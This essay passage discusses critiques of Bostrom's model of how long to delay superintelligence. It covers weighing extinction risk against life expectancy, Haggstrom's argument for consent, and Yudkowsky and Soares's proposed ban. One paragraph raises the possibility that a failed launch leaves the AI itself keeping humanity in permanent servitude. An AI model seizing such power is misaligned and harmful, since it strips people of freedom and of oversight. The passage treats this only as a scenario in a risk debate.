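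Another critic used the 97 percent result to question the whole approach. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could instead represent the share of people who die. Under that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be just as good as taking a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the first plan monstrous, and for anyone who cares about future generations the second is even worse, because it might leave no survivors.

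Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that choosing people to kill may be worse than letting technology advance. His answer is fair but incomplete, because his later models also add up years of life regardless of who gains or loses them, except where he discusses giving extra weight to the worst off.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist. The objection about consent seems his strongest, because calculating what would benefit people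 doesn't give anyone permission to risk their lives. But requiring consent doesn't necessarily favour delay, since people who will die during a long pause haven't agreed to the pause either.

Bostrom's critics also doubt that success would bring everyone 1,400 years of life. Some called the number arbitrary and said that a much larger one would make an immediate launch best in almost every case. But under the formula, raising life expectancy to a million years in the basic example would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Lowering it to 60 years would have a much larger effect, lengthening the wait to about 20 years.

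Failure could also be worse than the quick death for everyone that Bostrom assumes. Some readers worried that a few powerful people, or the AI itself, might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the best wait in the basic example would be 16 years.

Several readers called the choice between superintelligence and certain death a false one, because medical researchers could learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, or doctors could preserve the brains of the dying in the hope that someone can revive them later. Bostrom shows that better medicine would justify a longer wait, but he never estimates how likely such medicine is. In reply to his critics, he agreed that progress on ageing or brain preservation would be a good reason to wait longer. He added that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to have their brain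 preserved.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but they don't seem to want it to last for ever. According to Bostrom, they propose a treaty with no end date and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity make the transition to advanced AI safely. This would mean waiting a very long time for better researchers before launching.

Bostrom's own arithmetic supports their position if their assumptions hold. If a launch has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone and research can't reduce that risk, people can expect to live 14 more years on average with a launch and 40 without one. If the risk starts at 99 percent but research can remove 10 percent of it each year, the best wait is about 16 years. Future generations aside, they and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about whether researchers can make superintelligence safe within the lifetimes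 of people now alive.
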